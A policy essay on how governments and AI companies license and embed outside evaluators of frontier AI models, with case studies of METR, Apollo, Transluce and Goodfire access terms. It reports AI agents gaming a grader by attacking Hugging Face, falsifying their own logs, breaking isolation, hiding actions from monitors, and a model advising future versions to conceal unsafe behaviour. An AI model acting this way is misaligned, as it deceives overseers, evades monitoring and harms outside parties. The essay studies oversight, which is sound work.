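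The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence on grounds such as misleading the government, losing its independence or using methods that technology had made obsolete. The organisation would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the organisation a good reason to look for problems. It could also encourage lists of recommendations as long as Silicon Valley Bank's, because each recommendation might protect the licence. The government could reduce this problem by requiring the organisation to rank its findings and say which ones should delay a release.

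The bill also protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Injured people and the families of those who died would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an organisation that followed its legal duties could not be guilty of such misconduct. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt any evaluator, and few would enter the market. But women with PIP implants could at least sue TÜV Rheinland, and the risk of being sued gives a certifier a reason to be careful when inspectors are not. A cap on damages would preserve some of that incentive.

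If passed, the bill would override much of the state legislation and prohibit states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier AI audits and verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names Illinois's law as one of the bill's targets. This would spare developers several overlapping audits. It would also leave the country dependent on one official's standards for evaluators, and recent events at the accounting board show how quickly a regulator's leadership can change.

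### Europe's approach to outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk products, but not for frontier models. The code of practice commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as testing the models themselves. A developer may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds nobody suitable. The evaluators need relevant expertise, technical skill and proper information security, but they don't need a licence.

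The second exception is practical, because good evaluators are scarce. But a developer could offer a short deadline, a low fee and poor access, attract no one, and then claim to have searched. The Commission should ask what terms the developer offered and whom it turned down.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, regardless of the developer's choice, when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint experts to do the work, including members of its scientific advisory panel. The experts must be independent of the companies. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026, along with its other powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

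Appointing experts for a particular case suits a small market better than licensing every possible evaluator. The Commission can choose experts who understand the particular risk, pay them itself, and compare their results with those of the evaluator the developer chose. But the experts need time to learn how an unfamiliar company works. This power would be more useful if the Commission used it regularly on randomly chosen models, as well as when it already suspected a problem.

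### How much an audit can prove

A licence certifies an evaluator's competence, but not the depth of a particular evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe that depth. At the first level, an evaluator examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. This is about the best that evaluators do today. At the second, the evaluator sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company, including those from its security and internal use of models.

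The third and fourth levels require progressively stronger evidence. At the fourth, verification would be continuous, and the evaluator could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, the top two are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

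The PIP case shows why such a scale is useful. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits could show that PIP had a good quality system on paper, but could not rule out that it was hiding drums of industrial gel. Patients and surgeons saw only that the implants had a certificate. A regulator should therefore license evaluators for a particular level and type of risk, and require every report to state its level on the first page.

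Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, for instance when the developer updates the model. Many of them work for organisations that perform evaluations or would benefit from more demand for evaluations, so they have an interest in a large auditing industry. This makes their admission that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels more credible.

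### When certifiers compete

Hadfield and Clark count on competition to make private regulators better. This works when the buyer wants the truth. A bank that hires people to break into its own network wants to find weaknesses before a thief does, so testers who miss them lose business. A developer may also want the truth about how its models could be stolen, but probably not about dangers that fall mostly on other people.

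When the buyers of an evaluation want a pass, more competition among evaluators can make the results less reliable. New York drivers choose where to have their cars tested for emissions. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million of these tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Similarly, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from its two older rivals became more generous and less accurate.

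A rough calculation shows why the number of certifiers matters so much in a small market. The numbers are the author's inventions. Suppose an evaluator has *n* clients, each worth the same to it, and an honest bad report has a chance *s* of losing it the client concerned. A lenient report keeps the client, but has a chance *q* of costing the evaluator its licence and therefore all its clients. Honesty pays better when

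*q* > *s* / *n*

If two evaluators share eight developers equally, each has four clients. With *s* at 0.3, a 7.5% chance of losing the licence is enough to deter an evaluator from writing lenient reports. If eight evaluators share the same developers, each has one client, and that client can easily switch to another evaluator. With *s* at 0.6, the chance of losing the licence would have to exceed 60%, and no regulator is likely to catch lenient reports that often.

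This seems to favour having very few evaluators, but then the government may be afraid to revoke a licence. Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen in 2002, and its collapse left only four large accounting firms. When KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million rather than go to trial, partly to avoid leaving only three. An AI regulator with two licensed evaluators would face a worse dilemma. It needs lesser penalties that it can use, such as barring an evaluator from taking new clients or banning the individual who signed a bad report.

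Port inspections can make lenient safety certificates less attractive to shipowners, who choose and pay the private classification societies that certify their ships as seaworthy. Government inspectors in European ports record which societies' ships turn out to be unsafe, and inspect ships certified by societies with poor records more often. Choosing a lenient society can therefore delay an owner's ships in port. An AI regulator could likewise repeat more of the tests done by evaluators that had missed problems, and take longer to clear their clients' models.

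The leading classification societies also have an agreement about shipowners who switch societies. The new society must obtain the ship's records from the old one, and the owner must deal with overdue repairs before the transfer is complete. AI developers should be free to replace an evaluator who is slow or incompetent, but the regulator could require the same handover, so that unresolved findings still apply under the new evaluator.

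## What embedded evaluators may see, ask and publish

Contracts with the developers determine what the embedded evaluators who began work in 2026 may look at, whom they may question and what they may tell the public. A state licence can show that an evaluator is competent, but it does not give the evaluator access to the developer's building.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

An outside evaluator usually tests the version of a model that customers will use. These tests can show how good the model is at hacking, but they reveal much less about why it behaves as it does or what it did inside the company before release.

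Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which software grades the model's attempts at a task and training makes highly graded behaviour more common. If the grading has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. The habit may then appear only in situations that an outside tester never thinks to stage. Someone with the training records can search for attempts that earned high grades without doing the task. They can also test *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training, to find out when the habit began. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a discovery of this kind by OpenAI, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

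Tests of public models also miss unreleased ones, such as the main OpenAI model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, makes the problem worse. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Apollo thinks evaluators so need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Embedded evaluators could also read logs of the model's everyday work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. If the logs showed the model cutting corners in ways it never did in tests, evaluators would know that the tests were misleading.

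Inside access can also make a developer's claims more believable. A company might claim that none of its checkpoints tried to trick the training process, but be unable to publish the proof because it consists of secrets. Apollo Research argues that an independent organisation could read the evidence and publish only the conclusion. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, so they would need to know whether it was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

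METR tried a limited version of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered one month.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that one of his proposals was to bring outside evaluators into the companies. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes his promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

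Altman's phrase is ambiguous because employees have obligations as well as access. They can search the company's internal chat, read about projects they don't work on, and ask a colleague what went wrong last week, but they also promise to keep all of it secret. Evaluators want the same access without promising secrecy, and the more a company shows them, the more it has to fear from what they publish.

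Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluation. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the chief executive of Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter cites posts supporting the idea by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

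1. Developers do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control.
2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, who may report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company has a limited time to request redactions on a few specific grounds.
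4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

Several signatories run organisations that would get more work if developers followed their advice. But the conditions are specific enough to compare with a contract, and they give a regulator a useful starting point. A weakness of the third condition is that its permitted grounds for redaction include protecting critical intellectual property. Almost everything about how a company trains its models is intellectual property, so a company that reads the exception broadly can remove most of the evidence.

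### Bargaining over publication

In October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a source on the main difficulty, which is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its model is. The technique that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, for example, was a valuable secret and also made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

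That Wednesday, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced terms that met much of this proposal. Another source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible in the talks. The bad publicity may have helped, though the two sides could already have been close to a deal.

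Under Anthropic's terms, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

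METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on this basis.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
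- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

Anthropic decides which tier an evaluator gets. A company could use such tiers to give evaluators more access as they prove they can keep secrets. It could also keep an awkward evaluator in the lowest tier, where the company controls publication. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio to a higher tier after the review, and it would help to know what criteria it would use.

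Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiner teams at large banks. The day-to-day work is similar, but METR has no legal right to its access.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord, but the Reuters and NPR reports describe embedded programmes only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as the first phase of a longer programme that also supports its commitments under the accord. The details below come from Transluce's own announcement, press reports and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length. A dash marks a term that none of these sources gives.

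| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | – | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who study models' internal workings |
| **Duration** | Four months | – | Six weeks, from early December | – |
| **Question** | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? |
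| **Systems** | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, logs and safety documents | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's software |
| **Staff** | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers who can provide context | – |
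| **Redaction** | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| **Cooling-off** | – | – | – | – |

The questions are good, and Apollo's is the most ambitious. Apollo has divided the work into four claims to check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

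Goodfire's work is less like an assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such contract work may make models safer, but a regulator should not count it as independent oversight.

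Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace. Transluce's staff can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

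Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, which removes part of the benefit of working inside the company. If it finds that the released models are honest and the internal one is not, the public will read only about the released ones. The committee would know and could press OpenAI to act. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so nobody outside the organisation could object if the committee did nothing.

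The last row of the table may be empty because cooling-off rules exist but nobody has reported them. Such rules would help both AI companies and the public. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival, and the public has reason to worry about an evaluator who hopes to work for the company under review. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start, but that screening can't cover a job offer made in the final week.

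### Approved employees and attestations

Two rules in Apollo's agreement determine what its researchers can learn from conversation and what they can do with it.

OpenAI draws up a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, and Apollo can suggest additions. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. For example, an engineer might know that a monitoring system stopped working for two days and that nobody recorded the outage. If she isn't on the list, Apollo must tell OpenAI that she wants to talk before hearing the details.

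Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if the engineer does tell Apollo about the monitoring failure, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to it or look for a gap in the monitoring records, provided its access covers them. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot access the records, Apollo cannot report the failure, but it can write that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

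The attestation rule has a respectable justification. Employees misremember things, and one team often has a mistaken idea of what another is doing, so a report built on lunchtime remarks could be badly wrong. But evaluators can check a remark without giving the company a veto over it. Newspapers check what sources tell them by asking the company for comment, and can print the story if it doesn't reply.

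The list of approved employees is harder to defend. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are useful partly because a worried employee can approach one quietly. An OpenAI employee who is not on the list cannot do that with Apollo, and few are likely to volunteer after the three safety researchers were dismissed. Even if the approved employees are honest, Apollo will hear mostly from people OpenAI expected it to hear from.

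### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Transluce described its own access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Critics mostly object to particular restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

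METR's assessment is narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The agreed first phase covers a single training run, though METR can set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

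Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. The projects study models, tests or safeguards, so a company could pass all these assessments and still have broken a promise in its safety framework.

The dismissed researchers had seen some of the bargaining from inside. Mikita Balesni recalled that he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised far more in public. Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Both researchers have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

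OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment for early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access.

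The point about standards is only partly convincing. The industry has no agreed standard, but OpenAI had the open letter's five conditions two months before its announcement and Anthropic's terms about a month before. It could have explained why it rejected parts of them. Still, no law required OpenAI to admit anyone, and short pilots are a reasonable way for a company to find out whether it can work with outsiders. The follow-up in 2027 will be a better test of its intentions.

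### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack came before all of these agreements. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI at first invited them for two days and gave them transcripts of about 285 agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, so it invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which METR believes cover the vast majority of the agents involved. If the investigation had stopped after the first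 two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of that evidence.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. An outside tester could hardly have discovered any of this, because the findings depended on private records of what hundreds of agents wrote to each other.

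The investigators had more data than they could read, a problem that will affect every future investigation of this kind. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore used AI agents to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

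METR lists several errors by its analysis agents. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an obviously malicious action without making clear that it was malicious. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents lied in their analysis, but could not rule it out. An evaluator should ideally use a model from a different developer for this work, though a developer may not want its secrets sent to a rival's model. Running an open model on the developer's own computers could solve that problem, but the model would be less capable.

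The records were not fully reliable either, because some agents had experimented with falsifying the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, and the investigators found no large ones.

They could not test the main model, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. The agreement also excluded the questions a regulator would most want to ask:

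- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether its planned remedies were adequate.

METR had wanted a broader inquiry. In late July it called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reports. No court has yet tested that claim, which concerns a wider pattern that the investigators had agreed not to examine.

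OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and handling redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator that needs an invitation faces this pressure, but few would have published such an admission.

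A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents if companies won't agree to it.

OpenAI drew partly on the investigation for its own report about the attack. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's remedies, so readers cannot tell from their report whether the findings changed anything.

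### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

A separate project gives better evidence that evaluators can change what a developer does. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the researchers' company-issued devices stayed in the building.

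The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

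OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to disclose redactions independently, though they expected more openness in future. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed public list of unpatched holes would help attackers and possibly the agents themselves. Leaving the repairs unverified is harder to excuse, since repairs can go wrong, as Huawei's did. OpenAI could easily have invited the same two researchers back for a day to check them.

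### AI research at Anthropic

In its largest inside assessment so far, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI. If the speed-up is large, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR spent 11 weeks on the question and published its report on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view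 of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders would have had trouble reaching this conclusion. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report covers three recent unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

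Internal data was also a useful check on what staff believed. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Progress had roughly doubled. Both figures could be right, because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. But an evaluator who had only interviewed staff could have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

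METR had access to scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The agreed interview topics excluded the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers helped METR collect and analyse the data. METR believes these two know more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company, so their help was valuable, but it left METR dependent on them for part of its understanding.

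The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. Readers therefore have few means of checking whether those conclusions are right.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk that METR was worried about. This is a good argument against publication, but it does not apply to sharing the details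 with a government official who has a duty of secrecy. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

The assessment may also have consequences under Anthropic's own safety framework. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the framework, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that within weeks there would be an analysis of where the company stood against the framework, and new safety and security measures. He did not say what the measures would be, so his post doesn't show that the assessment changed any practice.

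### Who holds the power

METR has worked for months with the same two companies on very different terms. The assessment of AI research at Anthropic began before Anthropic's embedded programme and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions are not evidence of how the newer rules work.

| Work | Time inside | What the developer could remove | What METR could disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
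| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Six days | Any non-public information | Descriptions agreed with OpenAI, and a statement on whether anything else important was missing |
| Monitoring pilot, OpenAI | Three weeks | Sensitive information, from a broad summary | Nothing independently |
| AI research, Anthropic | 11 weeks | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
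| Embedded evaluation, Anthropic | From October 2026 | Narrowly defined categories | The nature of each removal, and whether METR thought it justified |

The developer has most of the power in all four. It chooses the evaluator, agrees to the questions, controls requests for more data, and can choose not to invite the evaluator back. OpenAI can also reject individual Transluce employees and choose which of its own staff talk to Apollo. In the earlier inequality, inside access raises *d*, the chance that a checker finds a shortfall, but these controls can lower *r*, the chance that the checker reports it.

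Evaluators have some influence too. A favourable report from METR helps a developer more than one from an unknown firm, and METR can refuse to put its name to a bad arrangement. Evaluators' strongest protection is probably the right to publish what a developer withheld. OpenAI supplied better data after the investigators wrote down what was missing from the first sets. But this works only on a company that wants a reputation for openness, and a company in serious trouble may prefer to look secretive.

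### Terms that a law could fix

A regulator need not write the whole contract. Evaluators and developers are better placed to choose the tests, the checkpoints and the computing budget. The law should settle the matters on which their interests conflict, starting with these:

**Scope.** Every embedded evaluation should cover models that the company uses only internally and check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. The developer and evaluator could add other questions but not remove these two.

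**Access.** The evaluator should be able to see whatever the company's own risk assessors can see, except customers' data and legally privileged documents. Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can accept something close to this. It still withholds model architecture, and an evaluator should be able to challenge that restriction when the architecture affects how well anyone can monitor the model.

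Any employee should be able to speak to the evaluator about safety without the employer's permission or knowledge. The company could give staff a short list of secrets to keep, as long as the list was the same for everyone. Whistleblower law would have to cover these conversations, and California's SB 53 probably does not.

The law should list the permitted grounds for redacting an evaluator's report and give the developer a deadline, perhaps 30 days. The published report should show where each redaction was made, and the regulator should receive the full version and be able to overrule the developer. If the developer neither confirms nor disputes an employee's account by the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish it as unconfirmed.

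Six weeks is too short for an evaluator to learn how a company normally works. Evaluators' contracts could run for at least two years, and a developer that wanted to end one early would have to give the regulator its reasons.

Regulators could require evaluators' staff to wait six months before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its rivals. American bank examiners wait a year, but AI secrets go out of date faster, and a long ban would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

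**Serious incidents.** An evaluator or official should be able to start work within days of a serious incident, without first negotiating which questions they may ask. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack reached their agreement with OpenAI nine days after the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible. That was quick for a voluntary arrangement, but the investigators had to accept a list of excluded topics.

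These rights would take some of developers' time and create a risk of leaks, though a law could reduce that risk by making evaluators liable for careless handling of secrets. The rights would not guarantee cooperation. The Hugging Face investigators relied on nine OpenAI researchers who took time to explain their data during a crisis, and METR relied on two people at Anthropic in much the same way. A resentful company could obey the law and still answer every question slowly. Evaluators should therefore record when they made each request and when they got a useful answer, and send that log to the regulator with the report.

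## Common testing standards

An evaluator with a licence, a secure budget and full access still has to decide which tests to run and what result counts as a pass. Each frontier AI evaluator and developer currently makes these decisions alone. Developers' reports on new models often give little detail about how the developers got their test results, according to NPR, so a reader can seldom tell whether two companies ran the same test.

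On 3 December 2026 the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor can confirm only that the company met them.

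### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Most technical standards begin as voluntary documents. Companies follow them once ignoring them becomes expensive.

European law gives companies that follow an official European standard a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities presume that the company complies with the part of the law the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees needs evidence. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it complies. Under the AI Act, a published standard creates this presumption only after the European Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

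Buyers and other business partners can also make a standard hard to avoid. Since the mid-2000s, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies have required shops to meet a private data-security standard, and few shops can afford to stop taking cards. A government could similarly refuse to buy untested models, and an insurer could refuse to cover them.

Stock exchanges also set conditions for the companies they list. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that include a yearly independent examination and public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Companies can easily list elsewhere, and nearly all do, so the proposal would matter much more if a large exchange copied it.

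Courts may treat a common test as a measure of reasonable care, so an AI developer that skipped a test its rivals all ran would have trouble defending itself after an accident. A developer that passed could still lose in court if the test was an easy one written by its own industry. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning off New Jersey and lost barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios, but an American appeal court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

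A weak standard is more dangerous under the European system, where passing gives a company legal protection, than in an American court, where passing is only evidence.

Finally, a government can make a standard compulsory. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would do this for frontier developers, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties, which include allowing independent evaluations and responding when the standards change. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the models covered.

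### The parts of a testing standard

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, designed its tests when it was about a year old. The testers first work out who might cause a harm, what that person cannot do alone, and how a model could help. If the threat is an amateur, the testers should ask the model the kinds of questions an amateur would ask, perhaps taken from recordings of real amateurs.

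The tasks have to cover the whole threat. The institute found that models' scores varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence of a low score on the others. The tasks that take the fewest resources are questions that software can mark. In longer tasks, a model gets tools and must, for example, find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Experts can also question the model themselves.

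The slowest method is an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. In late November NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on its draft guidance about these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless substitute and must show that it is a fair one.

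A standard should also specify how hard testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. Testers can write better prompts, supply tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or get around its refusals. They should practise on different tasks from the ones they score, or they may tune the model to the test questions and overestimate its ability.

The standard must set the threshold before anyone sees the score. Otherwise, a developer that gets an unfavorable result can argue that the threshold was meant to be slightly higher. A sensible threshold needs a comparison with people or earlier models. The human comparison depends on details such as whether the volunteers could use the internet and were paid more for doing well.

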